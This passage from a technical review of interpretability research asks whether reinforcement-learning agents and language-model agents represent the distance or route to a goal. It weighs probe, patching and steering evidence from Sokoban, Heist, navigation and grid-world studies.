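|---|---|---|
| Goal moves to (5,4) | stays 6 | north to south |
| A new wall at (3,1) closes the northern route | 6 to 8 | north to south |
| Goal moves to (3,1) | 6 to 3 | stays north |

If patching activations between the first pair flips the move, those activations contain information about direction, since the distance is the same in both. If patching between the pair with the new wall flips the move, the activations could contain the map, the length of a route or only the chosen move. In the third pair, the distance changes but the best move doesn't, so a policy that always takes the best move will act the same way whether or not its activations contain the distance. A test for distance therefore needs either a task where distance should affect the choice, such as one with a deadline, or an edit to the stored distance of one neighbouring square.

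The direction of the patch also matters. Copying activations from a run with the correct behaviour into one without it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether they are necessary. If a network holds two interchangeable copies of the distance, restoring either one restores the behaviour, but damaging only one has no effect. Language models also have backup components that become active when another component fails. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

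*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a patch can also fail because the saved activations don't fit their new context. It recommends testing both whether patching restores the behaviour and whether removal destroys it, and repeating both tests on new examples.

In Rodrigues and Kang's maze network, the effect of an intervention depended heavily on which activations were replaced and when, which probes alone would not have revealed. The network has two sets of activations, a high-level and a low-level state. At the end of processing, linear probes could tell from either state whether the drawn route was valid, with 96% and 92% accuracy. Replacing the low-level state with one from another maze, from step 4 onwards, reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points. The same replacement in the high-level state had little effect until the last step, where it reduced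 the share by 26 points.

Setting the low-level state to zero at a single step never lowered performance by more than 4.5 points. The network may be able to rebuild the missing information from the input and the high-level state, whereas a route from another maze misleads it. Testing only with zeros would therefore have suggested that the low-level state hardly mattered.

#### Why editing a readable direction may do nothing

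Steering adds a vector to the activations, and the natural choice is the probe's weights w. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that decoding a variable with a probe and then steering with it is a stronger test than doing either alone, because the policy may not use a variable that a probe can decode.

But a failed edit doesn't prove that the policy ignores distance, because the best direction for reading a quantity may differ from the direction in which activations move when it changes. Suppose one unit's activation is d + 3n, where d is the distance and n is something irrelevant, and a second unit's activation is n. Subtracting three times the second from the first gives d exactly, so a perfect probe has weights (1, −3). If the agent moves one step further away and n stays the same, the activations change by (1, 0). The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 is (0.1,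 −0.3), so a later layer that uses only the first unit would get a tenth of the normal change.

Luo and colleagues tested this distinction by steering activations along the probe's direction, at its calibrated size and at a larger one. They also learned edits from how activations change when a square in the prompt goes from free to blocked. As controls, they used random edits of the same size and edits learned from shuffled data. The calibrated probe edits had little effect in any layer, while the larger ones worked in some layers but not consistently. The edits learned from free-to-blocked changes shifted the models' preferences more reliably, mainly in late layers.

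Removing a direction can fail for another reason. Rodrigues and Kang found that deleting their probes' directions affected the network about as much as deleting random ones. In a separate analysis, they used several random seeds to train probes that predict whether the agent is within 5 steps of the goal. The probes on the high-level state were 85% accurate, but their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.06. Identical directions would score 1, and random ones about 0.035. If many unrelated directions allow much the same prediction, many remain after one is deleted.

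Better ways of choosing a direction may not help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven, including the probe's weights, the average difference between successful and failed answers, and three trained adapters. None consistently changed how often the model answered correctly, though the tests were small.

Information that probes miss can affect a language model's output, as it did in the image networks that count objects. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf on 72 combinations of language model and task. In five of them, adding a vector steered the model's answers even though three decoding methods failed to decode the answer from its activations.

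### Are goals in the network at all?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a network. One of their arguments is that different systems, or even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal through completely different internal processes (multiple realizability). Another is that a goal depends partly on the world outside the system. For example, a mouse that looks for something yellow may be looking for cheese without representing cheese.

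Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, and they support this with an experiment. They created two artificial classification tasks and trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of the two. They then used other classifiers to identify the task each network had learned from its raw weights. Both linear and nonlinear classifiers performed at chance.

The experiment has limited bearing on distance probes. Its classifier compared the weights of many networks, whereas a distance probe compares the activations of one network on many inputs. Weights are much harder to compare, because even a hidden layer of ten units can be reordered to give 3.6 million arrangements of the weights that all compute the same function. Each network in the experiment was also trained on a single task. A goal-conditioned agent receives its goal as an input, so its early activations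 will usually identify the goal, and the danger is that a distance probe will succeed too easily.

Chance performance doesn't show that the information was missing, either. A network's weights determine everything it does, so you could identify its task by running it on examples from both tasks and seeing which it classified correctly. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of classifier might explain the result, but consider this less likely because the linear and nonlinear versions failed in the same way.

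Their conceptual arguments apply more directly. Agents can encode distance in different ways (multiple realizability), so a probe trained on one agent may fail on another that encodes distance just as well. If the cheese is always the only yellow object, the distance to the cheese and the distance to something yellow are equal in every maze, and no probe can separate them without mazes that put the cheese and a yellow object in different places.

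Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found brain activity in mice that tracked progress through a task. They take this as evidence that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. An artificial agent could likewise encode its progress along a route instead of the number of steps remaining. If all the trips in an experiment have similar lengths, a probe for either quantity will seem to work even when the activations encode only the other, so the researcher needs to vary the trip lengths and test for both.

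## What networks trained by reinforcement learning hold about the way to a goal

Few researchers have run such a test on an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Most studies of these agents instead probe for the agent's location, the direction of the goal, the critic's estimates or the agent's next moves. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* does probe for how much of a task remains, but its label is a fraction of the run rather than a number of steps. It also includes a useful check of whether a wider probe's extra capacity helps more with the true labels than with shuffled ones.

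In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), agents had to find a goal in a maze and return to it each time they restarted somewhere else. A linear classifier decoded the agent's position from its recurrent layer, the part of the network that carries information from one step to the next. The critic's value estimate rose as the agent approached the goal, as an accurate estimate of future reward should.

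*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) tested whether the direction to the goal could be decoded from agents that travelled through London and New York. A small nonlinear decoder was off by about 60° on average, compared with 90° for random guesses. Both studies examined only what could be decoded from the agents.

### Distance from a sensor

Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, probed agents directly for distance to the target, in metres rather than steps. The agents moved through simulated rooms. Point-navigation agents had to reach given coordinates, and object-navigation agents had to find a type of object, such as a bowl. Each agent had a recurrent layer of 512 units that fed both the actor and the critic.

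The probes were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and can pick up nonlinear patterns. Well-trained agents rarely bump into things or retrace their steps, so the researchers recorded a person steering through the rooms, deliberately colliding with things and taking detours. They then ran every network along the same routes.

The probes easily decoded geometric distance from the point-navigation agents, but the networks had not computed it. A sensor gave the agents the distance and direction to the target at every step. The probes also worked on untrained networks, and they failed when noise replaced the sensor reading. The input practically guaranteed a high score, as it did in the fixed mazes that Sakib and colleagues studied.

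Dwivedi and colleagues removed units by fixing each one at its average activation. One point-navigation agent normally reached its target 88% of the time, and removing 50 random units made almost no difference. But removing the 50 units that best predicted the agent's distance from its starting point brought its success rate close to zero. Six of these units were also among the 50 best predictors of distance to the target, and removing only those six reduced performance drastically.

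The researchers conclude that the agent failed because it had lost the distance to its target. It may also have lost the direction, since the same sensor supplies both and fixing a unit at its average removes all the information it carries. One of the target units did respond more strongly as the agent got closer. The evidence for distance would be much stronger if raising that unit's activation by a set amount made the agent act as if the target were nearer.

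The object-navigation agents had no distance sensor, so any information about distance had to come from images and memory. The better of the two trained agents encoded more information about the target's distance, direction and visibility than the weaker agent or the untrained networks did. The distance information could simply reflect that an object such as a bowl takes up more of the picture when it is close. Removing the 10 units that best predicted whether the target was visible made the agent's routes much less efficient, more so than removing 50 random units. The agent therefore seems to use information about whether the target is visible, which is different from using the length of the path to it.

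### Straight lines and branching mazes

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied a transformer that has to infer the layout of each maze. A transformer is a network that processes a list of tokens and uses attention to pass information between them. Most of the tokens here are memories of an earlier walk through an unfamiliar maze. Each memory records a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The last token, the query, contains the agent's current state, and the network then picks an action.

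The network can adapt to a new maze in this way without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. It was trained with supervised learning to predict the optimal action in many different mazes. It has no critic and was not trained to maximize reward.

#### A value that fits the wrong distance

The first kind of maze was an empty 5×5 grid with a hidden reward. Fang and Rajan trained linear decoders on the query's activations to predict the value γ^d, where d is the number of moves to the reward. With γ = 0.8, the average error in the last layer was about 0.04. The error fell when they replaced d with the straight-line distance. Since the agent can't move diagonally, straight-line distance is the wrong quantity for choosing actions by value. They concluded that the network had learned the grid's geometry and that value could be decoded as a by-product.

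The comparison is weaker than it looks. If states and goals are equally likely to be anywhere in the grid, the straight-line values vary about 16% less than the true ones at γ = 0.8, so an equally good decoder would make smaller absolute errors on them. The grid also has no walls and therefore no detour states to test.

The evidence that the network represents direction is stronger. From the second layer on, a linear decoder could read the angle from the agent to the reward with high accuracy, and it could locate the agent to within about one square. Fang and Rajan propose that the network first arranges its memories into a map, then calculates the angle to the reward, and the agent moves that way. This would explain why the agent took shortcuts through squares it had never visited. After seeing only a roundabout route, it found the shortest one in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for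 random moves.

An actor that works like this does not need the distance to the goal until it arrives. In an empty grid, the angle to the goal is enough to pick a good move, just as directions alone were enough in the cube-moving grid of Hyeon and colleagues.

#### A tag instead of a distance

The second kind of maze was a branching tree with seven levels and 127 places, where the reward was always at the end of a branch. The longest trip, from one branch end to another through the root, takes 12 steps. The decoded value was reliable only within 2 or 3 steps of the reward. With γ = 0.8, which gives distant places usefully different values, the decoder explained at most 53% of the variation. An agent that moved toward higher decoded values would have no reliable guide for most of the longest trip.

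The tree allows a much simpler strategy. The agent has to choose between left and right only at the six places on the path from the root to the reward. Everywhere else, the best action is to go back towards the root. So the agent only has to know whether it is on that path and, if so, which way to turn.

Fang and Rajan found that linear decoders could tell from a memory token whether it belonged to the path to the goal. The decoders could also read the action that would reverse the recorded move, which is useful when the agent has seen part of the path only in the opposite direction. The network's choices were unaffected when the researchers let the last layer's query attend only to memories of the current place, but got worse when it could attend only to memories of moves off the path.

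#### Does the network plan?

Fang and Rajan also argue that the network doesn't plan a path when it chooses an action. They reason that planning a path would require retrieving the places between the agent and the goal. They measured how strongly each memory influenced the chosen action and found that memories near the agent and near the goal mattered, while those in between had little or no influence. When they blocked the query's attention to the places in between, one at a time, the network still chose correctly.

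This is good evidence about what happens at the moment of decision, but it does not rule out earlier path-finding, because the memory tokens exchange information among themselves before the query uses them. In the tree mazes, the tags became readable first at the two ends of the path and later in the middle, which suggests that the network joins neighbouring moves into a path and stores the result. Fang and Rajan describe this as caching. It is a kind of path computation, but it stores a yes-or-no tag rather than a count of steps.

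The interventions blocked access to memories but did not edit the decoded angle to test whether the agent would turn. The evidence that the network uses direction therefore comes from decoding and from the effect of removing information.

### Planned routes in Sokoban

The best-understood networks in this area play a version of Sokoban with four boxes to push onto four targets. Three studies examine the same kind of agent, a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. It has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. Information passes between neighbouring squares as the layers update.

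Like the cheese-seeking maze network, the DRC receives its targets as part of the board and has no separate goal input. Its actor and critic share all the recurrent layers.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict what the agent would do at each square of the board. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, or that it never would. The other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, or that it never would. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer of the network, so it could hardly have worked out the route itself. Probes given the raw board did far worse.

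Together, the predictions for all the squares form arrows that trace routes from boxes to targets. The arrows grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, on several routes at once. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it 15 more passes through its layers, the arrows matched its later moves more closely.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that a similar probe could predict box pushes 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy.

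#### Rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent follows these plans. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. To change its plan, they added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the first move of the long route to the square where that route begins. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random directions of similar size instead.

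| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random directions | 32% | 31% | 4% |

On standard difficult levels, Taufeeque and colleagues needed a more precise edit and had less success. Their edits to the box plan changed the push as intended 49% of the time. This rose to 82% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. Edits to the agent's own route rarely worked (7% and 21%). The plan clearly affects behaviour, but all these edits change where the agent goes, and none changes a distance while keeping the route the same.

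Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan and in a Sokoban agent without recurrence. In a non-recurrent network that Taufeeque and colleagues tested, the plan formed across the early and middle layers in a single forward pass, so a network can plan routes without the DRC's memory.

#### How a plan grows

A second study from the same group shows how the network builds these plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many of them need no probe. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square simply means that the network plans to push a box right from there. They call these path channels. The weights that update the channels are small grids called kernels, which compute a square's new value from the old values around it. The plan develops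 roughly as follows:

1. Kernels that process the picture of the board activate a few squares around each box, each target and the agent.
2. Extension kernels copy this activation to the next square in the same direction. Some work forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets.
3. Weaker kernels copy activation into the channel for a different direction, so the plan tends to go straight and turn only when it has to.
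4. Walls and targets contribute negative activation, which stops the route from growing through them.
5. At a dead end, the negative activation spreads back along the route and weakens it, so another route can take over.
6. Where several directions compete at one square, their channels suppress one another until the strongest wins.

The channels for the agent's path copy the box routes, shifted to the squares the agent has to push from, and add the path the agent takes to reach the box. Other channels extract the next move.

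Interventions support several of these steps. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 58%, compared with 11% for the 37 other channels. When they changed the negative activation at the wall to positive in a level with a dead end, the network's route went through the wall. Editing the path channels also redirected the agent more reliably than editing along probe directions. For the agent's own movements, the success rates were 53% and 21%, respectively. The probes had put some weight on channels that were only correlated with the plan.

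Four other networks trained from different random starting points developed similar channels and kernels.

#### How soon a move comes

Some path channels carry rough information about when a move will happen. The channels that extract the next move predict only that move. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels are better at predicting moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead.

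This division lets the agent store plans for two different moves from the same square. Suppose the agent plans to push one box right from a square and, much later, to push another box down from the same square. If both plans were in the short-term channels, they would suppress each other. Instead, the long-term "down" channel holds the second plan. Once the first push is over, the short-term "right" channel becomes inactive and stops suppressing the short-term "down" channel, which then takes over the second plan.

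The transfer depends on whether the first push is finished, not on a countdown reaching a certain number. A long-term channel can represent both a move 12 steps away and one 40 steps away.

On ordinary boards, the researchers found that the strength of the activation didn't fall with a route's length in the way a discounted or step-penalised value would. On boards much larger than the 10×10 ones used in training, activation does fade as a route gets longer, and the plan breaks down after 10 to 15 squares. This fading could in principle indicate how far along the route a square is, but the researchers treat it as a failure on unfamiliar boards. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 kept the routes going and let the network solve some levels of up to 40×40 squares.

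#### A length that no unit stores

If a network marks each square along a planned route with the direction of the next move, the number of marked squares gives the route's length, even if no part of the network contains that number. In the 5×5 grid with the wall, suppose a network planned the trip from (1,3) to (5,3) around the top. It would mark (1,3) and (1,2) with "up", the next four squares with "right", and (5,1) and (5,2) with "down". That makes eight marked squares, one for each remaining move.

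In Sokoban, adding up the box marks gives the number of pushes still to come, and adding up the agent marks gives the number of moves. The number of pushes is also the number of state changes if the state includes only the positions of the boxes. Both totals describe what this agent is going to do, which may take longer than the best solution.

The sum is too low when a route revisits a square, because the probes mark each square only with the next thing that happens there. If the agent has to walk three squares down a corridor and back, it has six moves left, but the probes can mark only four squares. The long-term channels may hold some of the missing moves.

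The critic probably uses a sum of this kind. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, placing a box gives 1, and finishing the level gives another 10, all discounted with γ = 0.97. With one box left to place, the value is about 7.5 if the agent needs 10 more moves and 4.6 if it needs 20. Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the critic's output from the recurrent layers, and these explained 98% to almost 100% of its variation. Probes given only each channel's average over the whole board did almost as well. That average shows how much of the board a channel marks, but not where. Probes given one square at a time explained only 41% to 79%. The researchers suggest that the successful probes were indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on.

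This is still an inference, because the label was the critic's output rather than the number of moves left. Value also depends on how many boxes are already on targets, and an average could reveal that count too.

#### Choosing the shorter route without measuring it

The network usually picks the shorter of two routes, but it may do so without the actor using this length. The 2024 study looked for separate values attached to competing plans and found none. The 2025 study suggests instead that both routes grow at once, only a few squares at a time, so the shorter one usually connects a box to its target first. That route then becomes stronger and suppresses the other.

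Suppose two routes have 6 and 8 moves, and each grows by one square per update from both ends. The shorter route is complete after 3 updates and the longer one after 4, so the difference in length appears as a difference in time. Bellman updates spread outward at a similar steady pace, but they store a number for every square they reach, while this process stores only a direction.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the idea in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They set the network's starting activations to encode all but the last two squares of each route. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which had built up a stronger activation. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, it chose the shorter.

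A network that compared total lengths should have chosen the 7-square route both times, but length made no difference to this network's choice. The experiment used a single purpose-built level, but it comes closer than any other experiment here to separating a route's length from the route itself. The researchers conclude that the path channels do not capture plan length at all, and that the critic likely computes it by counting active squares.

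So if a probe found the number of remaining moves in this network, it would be detecting information the network does contain. The critic may well use that number, but the actor could still choose every move without it.

### Targets in a maze

The cheese-seeking maze network is an earlier example of a goal stored as a place. In 2023, researchers found 11 channels in one of its layers that track where the cheese is, and they could partly control where the agent went by editing these channels. The finding doesn't show whether the network also calculates the distance from the agent to the cheese.

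A later experiment used Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent has several targets. It collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), opens the matching locks and then reaches a gem. The researchers trained a small convolutional network with PPO and tracked the average activation of each channel throughout each game. Several averages started strongly negative and jumped each time the agent collected something. In one channel of the fourth convolutional layer, the average rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 near the end.

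The average seems to track how many items the agent still has to collect. It moves closer to zero with each pick-up, which is one state change if the state is just the set of items collected. It doesn't count steps, since the clear shifts come when the agent collects an item rather than with each move towards it.

There are two reasons to doubt that it counts items either. First, the negative activation follows the corridors the agent still has to visit and clears from around an item once the agent collects it. The average therefore depends on how much of the maze is left to cover, so two distant keys could produce a more negative average than three keys close together.

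The second comes from a T-shaped maze. The researchers replayed the same moves four times with a single item in the maze, which was the blue key, the green key, the red key and then the gem. The average activations followed almost the same course each time but at different levels. If they tracked only the number of items left, the levels should have been the same. In normal play, the order of the items is fixed, so the identity of the next item nearly always reveals how many are left. The network may therefore have had no reason to learn the two separately.

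Linear probes could also identify the next target from this network's third convolutional layer with 99% accuracy. The direction of the next move was most readable in a later layer, where accuracy was 67%. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a six-layer transformer trained to continue recorded behaviour in a grid world. Linear probes deep in the network could identify the subgoal behind the behaviour, though the training data did not label it. Neither result shows whether the network represents the distance to the target.

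Interventions on the Heist agent greatly changed its behaviour, but the results don't fit well with the idea that its average activation counts the remaining items. The researchers put all four items in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks, where the agent normally went to the blue key first 93% of the time. They then added the same number to every activation in a layer. If a higher average meant that fewer items remained, raising it progressively should have sent the agent to the green key, then the red key and then the gem. In the fourth convolutional layer, adding 4.8 did send it to the green key 94% of the time. But the red key was most common, at 52%, when they subtracted 5.8, which should have corresponded to more items remaining. In the second layer, adding 0.3 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time, so the direction of the effect isn't consistent across layers.

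Setting activations to zero in chosen parts of the maze had a much more predictable effect. When the researchers did this everywhere except one arm, the agent went to that arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. Zeroing the activations in an arm also kept the agent out of it, whichever item was there. The negative activation thus works as a map of places still worth visiting. Testing whether the network also represents the number of items would require varying that number and the area left to cover independently, then checking which one the average activation follows.

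## Distance inside language-model agents given a goal

Two studies of language models trained probes to predict the number of steps left to a goal, which the studies of Sokoban, Heist and navigation agents did not do.

Like other goal-conditioned agents, these models choose a move based on their current state and a goal, but they were not trained on the grids or rewarded for reaching the goal. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, also writes out its reasoning before it acts, and that text becomes part of its input. It can therefore store the distance to the goal, or a chosen move, in the text rather than in its hidden activations.

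A language-model agent has no critic of its own, but *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) adds one that takes little compute, by training an estimator of expected reward on the model's hidden states during reinforcement learning. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small set of units encodes the expected value of the model's current state. Neither quantity is a distance to the goal. Unless the reward is discounted, a solution with fifty steps left can have the same expected reward as one with five.

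### Steps left in a fully visible grid

Arghal and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b grids from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, ranging from empty rooms to dense mazes. The model chose worse moves when the goal was further away. But distant goals mostly occur in large grids with many walls. After controlling for grid size and wall density, the researchers found that distance made a clear difference only in the larger grids.

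Researchers looked for a representation of distance in the model's activations by training linear and nonlinear probes to predict the length of the shortest path. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and again after the reasoning, just before the answer.

| Probe | When | Mean absolute error (steps) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Before reasoning | 3.16 | 0.40 |
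| Nonlinear | After reasoning | 2.67 | 0.36 |
| Linear | Before reasoning | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Linear | After reasoning | 3.13 | 0.47 |

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives the model a more accurate representation of the distance. The linear probe's results fit this, since both its average error and its R² improved. The nonlinear probe's results are a problem for the claim, because after reasoning it has the lowest average error in the table but also the lowest R². If the rows for before and after reasoning cover the same states, its average error fell by 16% while its squared errors grew by about 7%. That can happen when a probe gets closer on most states but misses badly on a few.

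These scores are also hard to judge because Arghal and colleagues don't compare them with a simple baseline, either in the paper or in the guide to their code. An R² above 0 means the probes beat a constant guess, but a much cruder guess than a path length might do that too.

Suppose the agent and the goal are on two random squares of an empty room, with equal numbers of rooms of each size. The open area inside the outer walls ranges from 5×5 to 13×13 squares, and the average distance from 3.3 to 8.7 steps. Guessing the average distance for the room's size gives an R² of 0.27 without using the position of the agent or the goal. Inner walls would change this figure, but if the probe data included all five sizes, the probes' R² of 0.36 to 0.47 looks less impressive.

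In the same study, other probes located the agent and the goal to within 2 squares on average, even in the largest grids. The Manhattan distance between two such estimates is off by less than 4 on average, so imprecise position estimates might account for much of a 3-step error. The study doesn't report results for detour states, which could have shown whether the probes detected any information about walls.

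One result counts against the idea that the probes only used positions. After the model reasoned, the accuracy of a probe that labels each grid square from the model's activations fell from 75% to 60%, and the agent and goal became harder to locate. A distance readout based on positions alone should have got worse as well.

But the reasoning text could explain the same improvement in other ways. The model may have listed or counted the squares on its path, and the activations could reflect that text. The length of the reasoning might also indicate distance, if far goals need more of it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a follow-up with some of the same researchers, found that length can be informative. Its probe predicted how strongly the model favoured one move over the others with a rank correlation of 0.77, while the length of the reasoning alone reached 0.64.

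#### The length of the plan

Arghal and colleagues also trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves from the activations of three tokens. They used the moves the agent actually made as labels, so the length of a predicted plan estimates how many actions the agent has left under its own policy.

The predicted length was exactly right 16% of the time before reasoning and 19% after. The median error was one step in both cases. The average prediction was 4.81 steps before reasoning and 5.05 after, compared with a true average of 4.93.

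The researchers take this as evidence that the model encodes coarse plans beyond the next action. The closeness of the predicted and true average lengths adds little support, because a decoder that always predicted five moves would match the true average just as well. The median error of one step means more if plan lengths varied widely. If most plans had four to six moves, always guessing five would do equally well, and the researchers don't report that comparison.

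The decoder might also have worked out the route itself. To check, the researchers varied its size, expecting a decoder that was solving the maze to improve as it grew. Two layers gave the best results overall, and four layers gave no consistent improvement. This is some evidence that the decoder wasn't solving the maze, but it is not conclusive, because the researchers had only 3,000 runs to train on and a larger decoder may have overfitted.

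With the two-layer decoder, accuracy on the next move rose from 42% before reasoning to 66% after it. For sequences of five or more moves, the decoder did better with activations from before reasoning, but even then it got all five moves right only 7% of the time. So the activations just before the answer hold more information about the next move and less about the rest of the trip, which could be enough for an agent that only needs to pick a move.

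#### Where the map is clearest

The researchers published layer-by-layer results for the map but not for distance. They compared layers 7, 15 and 23 in 11×11 grids. Information about the goal's position was already present in layer 7. The agent and the goal were easiest to pinpoint in layer 15, and the map was less clear again by layer 23. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, found something similar in a different language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, where units that tracked the agent's position, or whether an action was correct, were mostly in the intermediate layers.

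Arghal and colleagues' further conclusion, that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, does not follow from their probe results. Nonlinear probes labelled roughly 70% of squares correctly and no linear probe exceeded 39%, but a linear probe would have done poorly however the model stored its map. Each probe received the activations together with the coordinates of one square, and had to predict what was on that square. The answer depends on the combination of activations and coordinates, and a linear probe can only add up a separate score for each, as with separate state and goal embeddings.

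Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their linear probe separate outputs for every square. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe labelled 96% of squares correctly as free, blocked or not yet seen, compared with about 61% for always guessing each square's most common label. Their grids were smaller and their prompts listed the known squares by coordinates, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but their result shows that this model can represent a map linearly.

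A map can be present in an agent's activations without guiding its moves. Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on the decoded map and found that the agent's moves matched them less often (82.5%) than they matched the best moves on the true grid (87%). The decoded map is therefore at best a rough copy of what the model acts on, even though 58% of the agent's mistakes would have been correct on it.

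#### Patching one layer or all of them

To test whether the model uses this information, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. They kept only the pairs in which the model chose correctly both times, then copied activations from one run into the other. They tried this at four places: all the grid's tokens, only the tokens for the changed squares, the tokens just before the reasoning, and the tokens just after it.

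Copying a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Copying all the layers at once did change it, at either the grid's tokens or the token just before the action. In a control where the right move was the same in both grids, the model still chose that move in all 144 runs, so the copying didn't simply break the model.

The researchers infer that the information behind the choice is spread across layers. The success of copying all layers is weak evidence for this, because it was almost bound to happen. Copying every layer at all the grid's tokens is much like changing the prompt, since the rest of the network receives what it would have received from the other grid. Copying every layer at the token just before the action copies the model's decision.

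A simple explanation for the failures with single layers is that later tokens can still attend to the original grid in layers below the patched one. After the reasoning, they can also attend to the text the model has written, which often includes the move.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* tested how much the model's written reasoning influences its choice of move. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another, then forced it to choose a move. The model gave a probability of 60 to 67% to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, and 13 to 17% to the move that went with the grid in the prompt. Adding one sentence that recommended the model's second choice switched its preference in 62.5% of cases, even when it had been at least 95% sure of its first choice.

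Editing activations in the last 12 tokens of the reasoning had much less effect. Adding a steering direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, as often as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens in the best single layer worked in 21% of cases.

None of these experiments isolates distance. The best direction changed in every patched grid, whether or not the distance did, so if a single-layer patch had worked, it could have carried over the direction or the chosen move instead.

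### A distance for every move

Luo and colleagues studied separate distances to the goal for each possible move, which a policy would need to compare moves. Their agents were gpt-oss-20b and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The agents moved through 5×5 grids and saw only the four neighbouring squares, but every prompt listed all the squares seen so far.

The models often failed to reach the goal within the 24 steps allowed. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 13% of maps, gpt-oss-20b on 55%, and Qwen2.5-32B on 58%. They often got stuck going back and forth between two squares. For Qwen2.5-7B, this happened at least briefly in 81% of runs.

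The researchers' linear readout had four outputs, one per move, and each had to give the distance left after that move, again treating unseen squares as free. In the 5×5 grid with the wall, the agent has walked from (1,3) to (2,3) and just found that (3,3) is blocked. The correct outputs are then 4 for north, 4 for south and 6 for west. All three moves lead to squares at a Manhattan distance of 4 from the goal, so Manhattan distance can't show that going back west is a mistake.

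On new maps, the readout ranked a best move first in at least about 98% of states. It became accurate well before the final layer. For their later experiments, the researchers read distances from layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 17 of 24 in gpt-oss-20b and layer 51 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B, counting from 0. The gpt-oss-20b layer comes shortly after the one where Arghal and colleagues found the clearest map. This order would make sense if the network first built a map and then computed distances from it, but the two studies used different prompts and nobody has traced such a step.

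#### The test on detours

A second readout predicted the distance to the goal from every square on the grid, not just the squares next to the agent. Its errors were lower in the middle and later layers, both across all squares and on squares where known obstacles force a detour. On the detour squares, it was much more accurate than Manhattan distance, the only baseline Luo and colleagues used here.

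Manhattan distance is a weak baseline on those squares. On a grid, a detour always adds an even number of moves, because the agent has to make up every step away with a step back. Manhattan distance is therefore too low by at least 2 on every detour square. A readout that added 1 to it everywhere would halve the error on squares with the shortest detours without using any information about walls. But it would also increase the error on squares without detours, so low errors on both groups are better evidence than the detour result alone.

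In one respect, the readout for every square requires less of the network than the other readout, although it seems to reveal a whole field of distances. Suppose the activations record only which square is the goal, with one unit per square. For the corner (1,1), the probe can give each goal unit a weight equal to that goal's Manhattan distance from (1,1), and it can do the same for every other square. The distances then come from the probe's weights rather than from the network. Walls are harder to account for, because whether a wall lengthens the path depends on where the goal is, but the probe could still add an average correction for a wall next to a given square.

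This shortcut isn't available with the four moves, because both the agent and the goal vary, and no weighted sum of separate agent and goal units gives the distance between them. The network must already have combined information about the agent and the goal.

This result doesn't mean the network learned to compute distance, since random layers can also combine inputs in useful ways. Testing on new maps rules out a memorised table of distances, and a linear probe can't run a path search. But Luo and colleagues did not train a probe on the raw map or on an untrained copy of the model. Without those controls, we can't tell how much of the calculation the trained network did and how much the probe learned from its 1,200 training maps.

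#### Right readout, wrong move

The main finding is how often the readout and the model disagreed. The table gives the share of states in each category.

| Model | Both right | Only readout right | Only model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

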